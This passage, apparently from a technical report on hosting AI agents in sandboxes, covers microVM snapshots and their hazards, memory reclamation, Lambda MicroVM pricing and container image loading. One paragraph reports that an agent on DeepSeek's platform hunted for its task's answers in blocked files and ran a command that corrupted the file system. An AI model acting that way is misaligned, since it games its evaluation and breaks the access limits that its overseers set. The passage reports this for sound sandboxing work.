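The quick method works only if the agent's process has a single thread and no child processes when it is saved. If the agent has left a test server running, for example, DeltaBox instead uses CRIU, which saves the whole group of processes. Frozen copies also use memory. Without limits, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 saves, so DeltaBox can cap the number of copies and delete those the search can no longer reach.

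### What the waiting adds up to

Take a task with 50 saves and 10 restores, about what an agent might need if it saved regularly but seldom backed out. At the average times that Dong and colleagues measured, the agent would wait this long:

| System | 50 saves | 10 restores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 53.6 s | 4.2 s | 57.8 s |
| CubeSandbox | 42.0 s | 6.4 s | 48.4 s |
| CRIU, with a separate copy of the files | 4.6 s | 6.1 s | 10.7 s |
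| DeltaBox | 0 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |

CubeSandbox is faster overall than E2B on this task, despite its slower restores, because the task saves five times as often as it restores. E2B would be faster only if restores at least slightly outnumbered saves.

Each CRIU save took about 568 ms but delayed the agent by only 91 ms, because most of the save overlapped with the wait for the model. E2B and CubeSandbox had no overlap because the agent's program was inside the machine they paused. An operator who runs that program outside the sandbox could in principle take the snapshot while the model is replying, and recover much of the minute without DeltaBox.

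In the replayed searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. The averages imply only about two seconds of model and tool time per save, so these shares would be smaller with a slower model or longer tests. Most agents don't search this way, and an agent that works straight through a task may need a snapshot only when somebody pauses it.

Fast copying matters more in reinforcement learning, because each training step may start dozens of attempts from the same state. In a test with up to 64 copies, DeltaBox was 10 to 25 times as fast as E2B and CubeSandbox. Dong and colleagues calculate that the processors running and training the model would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. They derived these figures from separately measured times, not from a full training run. They also assumed that the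 processors sit idle while the sandboxes start, but some training systems keep them working during that time.

The comparison also favours DeltaBox because it restores less. Its copies share a guest kernel and any files outside the project's folder, and it saves neither. If the agent installed a package elsewhere on the disk, going back would not remove it. A hostile command that took over the guest kernel could also reach every other branch of the search. The boundary around the host is unchanged, so this sharing may be acceptable when all the branches belong to one customer's task, but not when they belong to different customers.

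DeltaBox's developers ran this small test themselves, and E2B's hosted service may perform differently from the copy on their server. Even so, tuning alone can't explain the gap between 425 ms and 2 ms, which is consistent with the difference between resuming a whole machine and copying one process.

### The hazards of identical copies

Two microVMs started from the same snapshot begin with the same memory, including values that should be unique or secret. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), by Brooker and other AWS engineers, examines this problem.

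Random numbers are the most serious case. A generator computes each number from its internal state, so two copies with the same state produce the same numbers. Programs use these numbers to create encryption keys and UUIDs, long identifiers that Brooker notes are widely used as database keys. If two copies of an agent create records with the same UUID, one record may overwrite the other. If both create an encryption key, they get the same one, so neither copy's key is secret from the other.

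The 2021 paper proposed two additions to Linux. The first would let a program mark memory that the kernel should erase when the machine is suspended. The second, SysGenID, would provide a number that changes after every restore, so that a program could detect the restore and replace its old values. Since version 5.18, Linux has supported a similar device, VMGenID, which provides a 128-bit random identifier that the VMM replaces on each restore. According to Firecracker's *random for clones*, Firecracker also notifies the guest kernel, which uses the new identifier as fresh randomness.

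This protects the kernel's random number generator, but some programs and libraries keep their own. For this reason, AWS supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. AWS's *Handling uniqueness with Lambda SnapStart* tells programmers who use a popular Rust generator to reset it after each restore. Itazuri's *ptp* (2026), a set of Linux changes from Amazon, offered a more general remedy, which the kernel has since adopted. It adds a counter to a virtual device called VMClock, and ordinary programs can watch the counter to detect restores. The counter already has its new value when the guest's processors start again, according to Chalios's *docs*, an update to Firecracker's documentation.

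Even a program that checks the counter can produce duplicates. If a snapshot is taken after the program has checked the counter and generated an identifier, but before it has used that identifier, every copy will use the same one. AWS therefore advises developers to create unique values only after a new microVM has started, and provides a step at startup for replacing old ones. This works for a snapshot prepared in advance, because the operator chooses what runs before it is taken. When a snapshot is taken partway through a task, the agent may already have installed any library, and nobody will have checked how that library generates random numbers.

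DeltaBox copies processes without restoring the virtual machine, so returning to a saved state would not change VMGenID or the VMClock counter. The processes still share the guest kernel's random number generator, which keeps advancing, but a generator inside the agent's own program would repeat its numbers unless the program detected the copy in some other way.

Snapshots also make secrets last longer. A password that would otherwise disappear when a program ends stays in the snapshot for as long as the operator keeps the file, and every restored copy contains it. Tracekit Box's placeholder keys help with this too, because the real key is never in the virtual machine and so never enters the snapshot.

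Network connections often fail after a restore. The remote server may have closed the connection during the pause, and two copies of a machine cannot both continue the same connection. According to Firecracker's *Network Connectivity for Clones*, copies also start with the same network settings and try to use the same network device on the host, so the operator has to separate their traffic. Firecracker 1.16.0 fixed a timing bug that could also break established connections on the channel between host and guest after a restore.

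A restored guest's clocks can be wrong in two ways. Its calendar clock may continue from the time of the snapshot until something corrects it, and a clock that is a day behind can make a new security certificate look invalid. Programs measure timeouts with a separate clock meant to count steadily forward. On some hosts, a bug fixed in Firecracker 1.14.4 made this clock jump by the length of the pause, so a sandbox resumed the next morning could have treated every pending timeout as expired. Prisma, a software company that suspends idle customer applications in Firecracker microVMs, also had to manage their clocks, though Orlenko (2026), in *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications*, calls snapshot restore "the easier case".

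Incremental snapshots, which save only the changes, have their own risks. Until version 1.14.2, Firecracker could corrupt their memory files for any virtual machine with more than 3 GiB of memory on Intel or AMD processors. Many coding agents need at least that much, and an operator who had never tested a restore might have discovered the damage only after losing the agent's work.

Restoring an earlier state can cause trouble even when only one copy of the machine is running, because it does not undo changes the agent made to outside systems. If an agent adds a row to a remote database and then returns to an earlier state to try another approach, the row is still there, but the agent has no memory of adding it. Dong and colleagues note that the agent can safely repeat a package download, but undoing a database write needs support from the database, such as a transaction that can be cancelled.

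## Agents hosted for hours: memory and price

For agents that run for hours, memory usually limits how many microVMs fit on a host more than boot time does. A microVM that boots in 0.6 seconds, as Depot's typically did, spends less than 0.02% of an hour-long session booting, but it occupies memory for the whole hour, even while the agent waits for the model.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent needs 2 GB while it runs tests, for a total of 12 minutes in an hour, and 0.5 GB for the other 48 minutes, an average of 0.8 GB. In a container, most of the tests' memory returns to the host kernel as soon as the test processes exit. In a microVM, the host supplies physical memory when the guest first touches it. When the tests finish, the guest kernel marks their memory as free, but the host still counts it as belonging to the virtual machine. After the first test run, the microVM may therefore hold 2 GB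 until the session ends.

Unique's *Agent Sandboxes*, a sizing guide for operators, covers agents that run under Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in its own virtual machine. Unique calls memory "the binding resource" and plans for 4 GiB and half a processor per sandbox, with one spare sandbox for every two active users. A hundred active users would need 150 sandboxes, with 600 GiB of memory and 75 processors. Servers with 4 GiB of memory per processor would run out of memory with half their processors still unallocated.

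### Why the host struggles to get memory back

Hosts already have several ways to recover memory from a virtual machine. Wu and colleagues, who built Tide for this purpose, explain why each works poorly for agents.

In *swapping*, the host writes memory pages to disk when no program has used them recently, and reads them back when a program needs them. An agent's microVM contains two kinds of unused page. Some belong to the *harness*, the program that runs the agent's loop, which does almost nothing while it waits for the model but will need its memory again. Others are left over from a finished test run, and nothing will read them again. The host cannot distinguish the two, so it wastes time writing the leftover pages to disk.

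With *ballooning*, a driver inside the guest claims some of the guest's memory and hands it to the host. Another method, virtio-mem, removes memory from the guest as if it had been physically unplugged. With both methods, someone has to decide how much memory the guest should keep. An amount that suits a waiting agent is too small for the next test run, which may then stall or fail. The host can't enlarge the guest ahead of time, because the next tool call isn't known until the model replies.

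*Free-page reporting* avoids that decision because the guest reports which pages are free, but the way the guest arranges its memory can make those pages hard to reclaim. Hosts often supply memory to virtual machines in *huge pages* of 2 MB, each the size of 512 ordinary pages, because they speed up the translation of guest memory addresses into host addresses. The guest kernel ignores huge-page boundaries when it allocates memory, so one huge page may contain mostly test data that is no longer needed and a few pages that the harness still needs. The host must then either keep the huge page and waste most of it, or split it to recover the unneeded part, which slows the harness.

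### How Tide separates the harness from its tools

Tide gives the harness and each tool separate sets of 2 MB blocks, which Wu and colleagues call *arenas*. It also adds a small program to the guest, Anchor, which contacts the model and starts tools on the harness's behalf. The harness can't do this itself if the host has moved its memory to disk. A session then proceeds as follows:

1. Anchor creates an arena for the harness and starts the harness in it.
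2. When the harness has a request for the model, Anchor sends it. If the wait outlasts a short grace period, and no other agent sharing the arena is still working, Anchor suspends the harness and the host writes the arena to disk.
3. When the model finishes its reasoning and begins its answer, Anchor asks the host to read back the memory that the harness will need next. Anchor resumes the harness when the reply arrives.
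4. If the reply calls for a tool, Anchor starts the tool in a new arena, which any programs started by the tool also use. Quick commands, such as listing a directory, skip this step because setting up an arena would take too long.
5. When the tool and all its child processes have exited, Anchor keeps the output and the host discards the tool's arena without saving it.

The guest stays the same size, so the next tool can use as much memory as before. The separate blocks also let the host discard whole huge pages without affecting the harness's memory.

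Tide requires changes to the guest kernel and Firecracker, but not to the host kernel. The VMM looks up each reported address in its own records for that guest, so a hostile guest should be able to give away only its own memory. The new channel between guest and host still adds code that an attacker could try to exploit.

### What Tide saved

Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, including log recovery and table merging. They used one run per task in each of three harnesses. The comparison system was Firecracker with free-page reporting switched on.

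| Harness | Reduction in memory use over time | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

The extra time came from reading the harness's memory back from disk. In a separate test, the researchers ran eight scripted tasks, such as editing documents and processing media, without a model. The six tasks that normally took more than a second finished within 1.7% of their usual time.

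The researchers also tested HyperAlloc, an earlier system that lets the host take back free guest memory directly. It used about as much memory as the ordinary Firecracker setup, because the tools in these tasks used little memory. Nearly all of Tide's saving must therefore have come from moving the waiting harness to disk. The experiment provides much less evidence about tools that briefly need a lot of memory, such as a test suite that takes several gigabytes. Those tools cause the bigger problem in the bug-fixing example. An operator can also swap out an idle harness in a container, so Tide's percentages don't measure how much memory virtual machines waste compared with containers.

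The reduction in a sandbox's total memory would also be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers subtracted the memory already in use when each replay began. If that starting amount were 300 MB and the agent used an average of 500 MB beyond it, a 41% reduction would save 205 MB out of 800 MB, or about 26%. On a crowded host, many agents would be reading from the same disk, so the delays could be longer than in these tests.

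Some platforms run the harness outside the microVM. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the agent's loop on its own systems and the microVM runs only the tool calls. The microVM then has no waiting harness to move to disk, though it may still hold memory left over from finished tools.

### Two ways to rent microVMs from AWS

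AWS handles the host's memory problem for customers of Lambda MicroVMs, the service it launched in June 2026, and charges them according to size and use. A customer chooses a baseline size, by default one processor and 2 GB of memory. The microVM can grow to four times its baseline, up to a maximum of 16 processors and 32 GB. AWS charges by the second for the baseline while the microVM is running, and for anything above it only while the workload uses it. A customer therefore doesn't have to pay all the time for a sandbox big enough to run an agent's tests.

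The customer's software can suspend an idle session, or AWS can do it automatically after a set idle period. AWS then takes a snapshot and stops charging for processors and memory, but charges for writing, storing and reading the snapshot. AWS limits each microVM to eight hours, including the time it spends suspended. A developer who suspends an agent at the end of the day can't resume it the next morning, so they have to save anything worth keeping elsewhere first.

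AWS already had another service for running agents, AgentCore Runtime. According to Techstrong.it, Lambda MicroVMs provide a more general environment and add suspend and resume.

AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes in November 2026 for customers who already rent whole machines from its EC2 service. Many of these customers use Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines in groups called *pods*. Nitro Sandboxes can put each pod in its own microVM, and can do the same for tasks in ECS, AWS's own container service. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the customer turns this on for a pod by setting one field in its configuration.

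Each sandbox uses processors and memory from the rented machine but runs beside it, directly on Nitro, AWS's hypervisor, so it needs no nested virtualization. AWS claims "near-native performance". According to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), the feature is free, though customers still pay for the machine and any management service they use with it.

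The feature is free, but its limits can cost money indirectly. InfoQ lists three from AWS's documentation: sandboxes can't directly access a graphics processor, are limited to five per virtual processor, and get half the compute on machines whose processor cores run two threads each. A workload that keeps its processors busy could therefore need almost twice as many of those machines. This last limit may exist for the same reason AWS turned off the second thread on its Lambda hosts.

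### A bill for 1,000 sessions

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 one-hour sessions on Lambda MicroVMs, each active for 12 minutes and idle for 48. AWS's pricing page gives these rates for Virginia:

- $0.0000276944 per processor per second
- $0.0000036667 per GB of memory per second
- $0.0038 per GB written to a snapshot, and $0.00155 per GB read
- $0.08 per GB of snapshot storage per month

Each microVM is assumed to have the default size and never exceed it, to start from a 2 GB image, and to write and read 2 GB each time it is suspended and resumed. The operator's software is assumed to suspend it as soon as it is idle. The bill excludes network traffic, the model itself, and the $0.16 a month for storing the image.

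At these rates, running one microVM costs about $0.000035 a second, or 12.6 cents an hour. The total for 1,000 sessions depends heavily on how the idle time is divided:

| Idle time in each session | Running | Launches and snapshots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes, never suspended | $126.10 | $3.10 | $129.20 |
| One suspension of 48 minutes | $25.22 | $13.98 | $39.20 |
| Four suspensions of 12 minutes | $25.22 | $46.08 | $71.30 |
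| Sixty suspensions of 48 seconds | $25.22 | $645.28 | $670.50 |

Suspending and resuming once costs 1.07 cents, however short the pause. The pause has to be long enough to save at least that much:

shortest worthwhile pause = $0.0107 ÷ $0.000035 per second ≈ 306 seconds

Suspending a microVM saves money only if it stays idle for more than about five minutes. The threshold is the same for larger microVMs if the snapshot grows in proportion, because AWS keeps the ratio of processors to memory fixed. A smaller snapshot would lower the threshold.

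AWS's developer guide gives "waiting for AI" as an example of idle time when a microVM can be suspended. At these prices, suspending it then would usually lose money, because most model replies arrive well within five minutes. Suspension makes more sense when the agent is waiting for a person. In AWS's pricing example, 100 developers each suspend a sandbox six times a day for an average of 55 minutes, and reading and writing snapshots makes up only about 11% of the bill.

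Automatic suspension saves less than the table suggests, because AWS charges for the idle period before it suspends a session. AWS set this period to 15 minutes in its launch demonstration. With that setting, the sessions with a single 48-minute pause would cost $70.67 instead of $39.20, and those with 12-minute pauses would never be suspended.

The running charge for the suspended sessions is $25.22 if the microVM stays within its baseline, but it would rise to $100.88 if the tests used four processors and 8 GB for all 12 active minutes. Heavy tests could therefore cost about as much as the idle time that suspension avoids.

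Memory limits how many agents fit on a host, but most of the always-on bill is for processors. They account for $99.70 of the $126.10 running charge, though they are idle four-fifths of the time. Some services charge only for the processor time that programs use. *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes this pricing for Cloudflare's container-based sandboxes, and AWS uses it for another product, Lambda Web Functions. If AWS kept its MicroVM rates but charged only for processor time used, the always-on bill would fall from $129.20 to $49.44 without any suspensions. This pricing would also make short waits for the model cheaper, which suspension can't do.

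### How much of the bill pays for isolation

The same sessions would cost much less in containers on a rented machine. AWS lists an m7g.xlarge, with four processors and 16 GB of memory, at $0.1632 an hour. This comparison reserves 2 GB for the host's own software and uses the earlier example's assumption that each session needs 2 GB when active and 0.5 GB when idle.

Ten containers would fit on this machine. They would run out of memory only if seven or more were active at once, which would happen less than 0.1% of the time if the sessions were independent. The 1,000 sessions would then take 100 machine-hours and cost $16.32.

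The same machine could instead run each session in a microVM using Nitro Sandboxes, assuming that they support this machine type and that the sessions can share processors. If each microVM keeps its full 2 GB after the first test run, only seven fit in memory, although the limit of five per processor would allow 20. The work then takes 143 machine-hours and costs $23.34.

The always-on Lambda bill is $112.88 higher than the container bill, and the difference has three parts:

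| Reason for the difference | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Memory that each microVM keeps (seven sessions per machine instead of ten) | $7.02 |
| A whole processor for each session (four per machine instead of seven) | $17.46 |
| Lambda's higher prices for the same processors and memory | $88.40 |

Isolation directly accounts for only about 6% of the difference. The processor reservation is not an isolation cost, since an operator could also reserve a processor for a container. The last part mostly pays for AWS's work in finding the hardware and keeping spare capacity ready, and for the option to pay by the second. It may include some of AWS's isolation costs, such as leaving the second thread of each core unused, but a customer can't see those separately.

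For an operator who already runs the machines, however, $7.02 is a 43% increase over the container bill. The increase would shrink if free-page reporting or a system like Tide returned the tests' memory to the host, and would nearly disappear if the tests needed no more memory than the waiting agent. It would grow if the tests needed much more memory for a shorter time.

These figures assume that every rented machine is full for every hour the operator pays for. Lambda would be cheaper for sessions with one long pause if the machines running Nitro Sandboxes were less than about 60% full on average. For sessions that Lambda never suspends, the threshold is about 18%.

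## Delivering the software inside the sandbox: AWS Lambda's image loading and Readie

So far, we have mostly assumed that the sandbox's software is already on the host. Before the bug-fixing agent can run a test, it needs a Linux file system, the right version of Python and the project's packages, which can add up to several gigabytes. On a host that has never run this image, copying those files can take far longer than booting a guest kernel.

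### From layers to a virtual disk

Developers usually build a container image from a list of instructions called a Dockerfile. Each instruction that changes files creates a *layer*, an archive of the files it added or changed. From bottom to top, the example agent's image might have layers for Ubuntu, Python, the project's packages and its source code. A host that already has the Ubuntu layer downloads only the others, and a developer who changes the source code has to rebuild only the top layer.

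To start a container, the host unpacks each layer into its own folder and uses a union file system, such as overlayfs, which DeltaBox adapts, to present the folders as one tree. *Slacker* (Harter, Salmon and colleagues, 2016) explains how this works in Docker. When a program opens a file, the file system searches the layers from the top down and returns the first match. If a higher layer has deleted the file, a marker hides the copy below. When a program changes a file, the file system first copies it into a writable top layer, so other containers can keep using the original.

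A Firecracker microVM can't use these folders, because the host gives it only a virtual disk, which is a series of numbered blocks. The operator has to write the combined layers onto that disk as a file system that the guest kernel can read.

Some other VMMs avoid this step by letting the guest open files in a host folder through an interface called virtio-fs. Firecracker's developers ruled this out to keep the host's file-system code out of the guest's reach. Agache and colleagues needed only about 1,400 lines of code to handle the virtual disk's read and write requests.

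*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform where the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent was looking for the answers to its task in files that the platform had blocked. It tried an obscure command that swaps the contents of two files, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. An agent that did this on its own virtual disk would damage only its own files.

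But the virtual disk makes storage harder to manage. DeepSeek runs both containers and microVMs, and had to add a second disk format for some microVM workloads, partly because Firecracker lacks virtio-fs. Converting an image also changes its digest, the fingerprint that identifies its exact contents. *Seekable OCI* (2026) avoids this for containers by leaving the image unchanged and adding a separate index, but a microVM still needs a disk.

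Memory use also rises, because the host keeps recently read disk blocks in memory and each guest kernel keeps its own copy of the same data. Huang and colleagues let microVMs read the host's copy directly, which cut peak host memory by 40.2% in a test but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. This suits a company running its own training jobs. A public cloud provider has to be more careful, because sharing files between microVMs creates the same timing risk as samepage merging.

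### How Lambda avoids copying the whole image

Lambda originally accepted programs of up to 250 MB, and the host downloaded and unpacked the whole program for each new microVM. In 2020 AWS began accepting container images of up to 10 GiB. Brooker, Danilov and colleagues (2023), in *On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda*, explain why the old method could not cope. Lambda can start 15,000 sandboxes a second for one customer, and copying a 10 GiB image to each would need about 1.3 petabits of network capacity per second. (The paper gives 150 petabits, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

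Most of that copying would be unnecessary. Harter and colleagues started containers from 57 popular images and found that downloading and unpacking took 76% of the startup time. On average, the containers read only 27 MB before they were ready, or 6.4% of the unpacked image. The tasks were deliberately small, such as printing "hello", so a program doing real work would read more.

AWS therefore prepares each image once, when the customer uploads it. First it *flattens* the image, unpacking the layers in order onto a single ext4 file system, a standard Linux format. Ordinary file-system software may write several files at once and record the current time, so flattening the same files twice could produce different blocks. AWS's version writes files one at a time and sets the timestamps itself, so unchanged files produce identical blocks.

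AWS then cuts the disk into 512 KiB chunks, about 20,000 for a 10 GiB image, and puts them in S3, its storage service. Smaller chunks would expose more duplicates but need more requests.

When a microVM starts, its disk appears complete to the guest kernel, even if none of the customer's chunks are on the host. When a program first reads a file, the guest kernel requests the relevant blocks, Firecracker passes the request to a helper program on the host, and the helper fetches the chunk that contains them. Fetching chunks only when they are needed is called *lazy loading*. If the program writes to the disk, the helper saves the changed pages separately on the host, so the original chunks never change and other microVMs can use them.

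The first version of this system connected Firecracker to the helper through FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. Each new read passed through four threads, and waiting for the host to schedule them caused uneven delays under load. By 2023 AWS was replacing FUSE with a more direct method.

### Sharing data between customers

Many customers start from the same base images, so their disks share many chunks. Brooker and colleagues found that about 80% of newly uploaded functions contained no new chunks, mainly because automated systems kept uploading the same software. In the other 20%, an average of 4.3% of the chunks were new. If all uploads were the same size, less than 1% of the uploaded data would be new.

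Encryption normally prevents this saving, because two customers with different keys turn the same chunk into different data. AWS solves this with *convergent encryption*, which derives the key from the chunk itself:

1. AWS computes a hash of the chunk, a short fingerprint of its contents, and uses it to make an encryption key.
2. It encrypts the chunk with that key. Identical chunks get identical keys, so they still match after encryption and AWS stores only one copy.
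3. It lists the image's chunks and their keys in a manifest, and encrypts the keys in that list with a key unique to the customer.

A host can decrypt manifests only for customers whose functions it has been assigned to run, so an attacker who took over the host could not read other customers' private code from the shared storage. Someone who already has the same data as a chunk can compute its key and decrypt it, but this is harmless for public data such as a copy of Ubuntu.

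One damaged shared chunk could also stop many customers' functions. AWS limits this risk by including an extra value, a *salt*, when it calculates each chunk's key. Changing the salt over time or between data centres creates separate copies of the same chunk, which takes more storage.

Deleting old chunks is risky for the same reason, since AWS keeps no central record of which images use which chunks. AWS periodically opens a new storage area, copies over everything still in use, and retires the old area, leaving it readable for a while before deleting it. If anything tries to read from the old area during that time, an alarm alerts an engineer and stops further deletion.

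### Caches and late failures

The helper looks for a chunk first on its own host, then in a cache shared by nearby hosts, and finally in S3. Over a week in one large region, a median of 67% of chunks came from the host, 32% from the shared cache and 0.06% from S3. Reads typically took less than 0.1 ms from the host and around 2.75 ms from the shared cache, including decryption. The median fetch from S3 took 36 ms.

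At those speeds, a program that read 1,000 chunks one after another, about 500 MB, would wait roughly one second, compared with 36 seconds without either cache. There is also a 63% chance that at least one of those 1,000 reads will be among the slowest 0.1%. The shared cache therefore splits each chunk into four pieces and computes a fifth from them. The helper requests all five and rebuilds the chunk from whichever four arrive first.

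If the caches were suddenly empty, S3 could receive up to 500 times its usual traffic. Brooker and colleagues say that S3 could handle the load, but slower starts would leave more requests in progress, which would make Lambda start even more microVMs. AWS limits simultaneous starts to prevent this feedback loop, and tests whether the system can recover from empty caches.

Lazy loading can also postpone a failure from startup until the container is running. Kliukovkin (2026), in *The Lazy Pod That Lies*, tested lazy loading on containers holding AI models. With one popular loader, a container was ready in about 17 seconds whether its image was 2 GB or 140 GB. Reading every file in a 14 GB image then took 105 seconds, compared with 72 seconds to download the image and start it in the usual way. When the loader's cache filled its disk, running containers began failing to read their files. One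 container passed every health check for 196 seconds after the loader started logging errors.

Those failures came from one loader with its default settings, and AWS's system works differently. But an agent's operator could easily mistake such a failure for a broken test, because the sandbox would have started normally.

### A different image for every task

AWS's caches work well partly because a few images cause most of Lambda's sudden peaks. Training and testing agents can instead require thousands of sandboxes, each with a different image.

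The DeltaBox tests took their problems from SWE-bench, whose full version has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task needs the project as it was just before a particular bug was fixed, with packages that suit that version. The research organisation Epoch AI built images for 2,290 of the tasks. Stored separately, the original images would have taken up 3,129 GiB, but they needed only 684 GiB because many shared layers.

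Converting each image into a separate virtual disk would lose that sharing and need nearly five times the space, unless the storage system removed duplicates as Lambda's does.

Epoch AI cut the total to 67 GiB, mostly by moving files into layers that more images could share. In a typical image for Django, a web framework, the top layer was 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's Git history. Moving the history to a lower layer reduced the top layer to 40 MB. SWE-bench has 850 Django tasks, so if all their images were similar, this change alone would reduce the total size of their top layers from about 280 GB to 34 GB.

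The images for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified shrank from 189 to 30 GiB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) describes shrinking them further, to 5 GiB, by also removing unnecessary files and compressing the rest. LogicStar says that setting up the original images on a new machine could take 30 hours, partly because the image servers limited downloads. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on training an AI model, describes the same limits blocking large numbers of sandboxes, and the model's developers set up a private image server with lazy loading.

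DeepSeek's collection is much larger. In one week its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 *workspaces*, which hold a task's code and packages, totaling 82.8 TB. Its microVMs used another 50.9 TB. Within a single job, the median container image served three sandboxes and the median microVM image served one, so a host had little chance of reusing what it had downloaded.

Lazy loading still helped, because agents read little of each image. Huang and colleagues sampled images of 4 to 12 GB and found that programs read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data while running. They also started 8,192 containers on ten machines. The whole job took about 35 minutes with lazy loading, as fast as when the images were already on the machines, and more than an hour when complete images were downloaded first. This test used containers, and microVMs may gain less because their disk format can require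 more small reads over the network.

Another option is to use fewer images. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes using nine shared images instead of thousands. Each of the nine has common packages for one kind of work. The agent installs anything else itself, which takes time and requires network access.

### Readie's shared startup snapshots

Even with every package on the host, a Python program has to *import* the ones it uses, which means loading and running their code. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed this for three large packages. Each import took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds from source files, or 1.0 to 2.8 seconds if Python had already compiled them. It took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to restore a memory snapshot taken after the import.

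Choosing what to put in the snapshots is difficult. Making one for every combination of packages in the researchers' tests would require 1,308 snapshots and 279 GB of storage. A single snapshot with every package would be slow to restore. The platform also can't rely on asking the agent at the start which packages it will need, because in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

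Readie keeps a few dozen snapshots, each containing a different group of packages. It picks the one that should start a script soonest, then imports whatever is missing. From 50 test restores, the researchers estimated the startup time as:

startup time = 0.32 s + (0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB) + time to import missing packages

Suppose a package occupies 100 MB and takes two seconds to import. Adding it to a snapshot delays every script that uses the snapshot by 0.31 seconds, but saves two seconds for each script that needs the package. Including it saves time overall if more than about 16% of those scripts need it.

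To choose the snapshots, Sivaraman and colleagues collected 15,299 scripts from public notebooks, AI-generated code and agents' debugging sessions, and measured each package's size and import time. Readie's planner starts with no snapshots and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the total startup time, until no other useful snapshot fits in the storage budget. With a budget of 10 GB, it chose 33 snapshots.

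The researchers call the result near-optimal, but they couldn't compute the best possible choice, because an exact solver failed to finish within an hour even for 100 scripts. A slower search improved on Readie's choice by at most 7%.

They then tested Readie on 1,535 scripts that it had not used for planning, and on 832 more that a different agent had written without seeing the planning scripts. Dividing their totals by the number of scripts gives these average startup times:

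| Method | Similar scripts | Independently written scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages for each script | 17.1 s | 19.9 s |
| One large shared image | 4.9 s | 6.1 s |
| A separate snapshot for each set of packages | 2.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Readie | 0.8 s | 1.9 s |

Readie was faster than separate snapshots mainly because its snapshots all fitted on the host, while most of the separate ones had to be fetched over a network at 100 MB a second. When the separate snapshots had enough local storage, the two methods were about equally fast, but Readie used a fourteenth of the space. Readie's slowest starts were noticeably slower on the independently written scripts, where one in twenty took more than 7 seconds.

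Readie's benefit over an agent's whole task was modest. In a replay of 1,084 recorded data-analysis tasks, it reduced total running time from 4.40 to 3.35 hours, or about 3.5 seconds per task. Those times cover only starting sandboxes and running code, so the saving would be a smaller share of a session that also includes waiting for the model.

In Readie, each sandbox is a separate container behind gVisor, with no virtual machine. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "container-level isolation". They didn't test the method with microVMs. A microVM snapshot would also contain the guest kernel and its memory, so fewer snapshots would fit in 10 GB.

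Copies of a snapshot can repeat each other's random numbers if a package seeds its generator during import, a problem microVM snapshots share. Some Python packages also alter other packages when imported, so a script might behave differently because of a package it never requested. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of the snapshots.

Readie would probably not help the bug-fixing agent much, because an old project may need versions of Python and its packages that the snapshots don't contain. It is better suited to an assistant that writes many short data-analysis scripts with the latest versions of a few popular packages. In one part of the study, 82% of the scripts examined belonged to a group built around three such packages, NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn.

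### Keeping images, snapshots and hosts patched

An operator running containers has only the host kernel to patch, while one running microVMs also has to patch the guest kernel and the VMM, and rebuild any snapshots that contain old software.

A microVM that boots cold is fairly easy to update because its kernel is a separate file on the host, and the operator can replace that file without changing the customer's image. Running microVMs keep the old kernel until they stop, which happens within 12 hours in Lambda.

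To apply these patches, AWS shuts down each Lambda host and starts a new one from an updated machine image, with new versions of Firecracker and both kernels, according to Agache and colleagues. AWS replaces the whole host instead of installing patches individually because it had learned that package managers can produce different results on different machines, which makes a large fleet hard to keep consistent. Engineers then check that the patch has reached every machine.

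Long agent sessions make this harder, because the operator has to wait for them to finish or save them before shutting down the host. Lambda MicroVMs can run for at most eight hours, which limits that wait. An operator who lets agents run for a week may have to choose between delaying an urgent patch and interrupting their work.

Snapshots take more work to update because a restored microVM continues with the kernel and libraries that were in memory when the operator saved it, and replacing the files on disk doesn't change them. The operator has to boot the patched kernel, start the software again and take a new snapshot. In Lambda MicroVMs, AWS does this by building a new numbered version of the image from the customer's Dockerfile. The operator can't update a paused agent this way without losing its running programs, but can let it continue with the old software, or save its files and restart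 it in a new sandbox.

Readie's snapshots work only if the file system hasn't changed since Readie made them. Updating one package in the shared image would mean rebuilding all 33 snapshots, though that is much less work than rebuilding 1,308.

DeepSeek reduces this work by keeping the base system, the workspace and the agent's tools in separate layers. If the tools were built into every container image, one update could require rebuilding as many as 102,171 images. With separate layers, engineers rebuild only the tools, and the system combines them with an existing workspace when a sandbox starts.

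Patching can also change benchmark results. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's build instructions generally don't fix the versions of the packages they install, so an image rebuilt today may differ from one built last year. An operator who wants comparable results therefore has good reason not to patch old images. This is usually safe behind a strong boundary, because an agent that can already run any code in its sandbox gains little from a flaw in an old library inside it. Flaws in the host kernel or the VMM are more urgent. But if the sandbox holds private data or access keys, an old library is a greater risk, because a malicious file or web page could exploit it to steal them.

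## METR's Hawk: deciding what a sandbox may reach over the network

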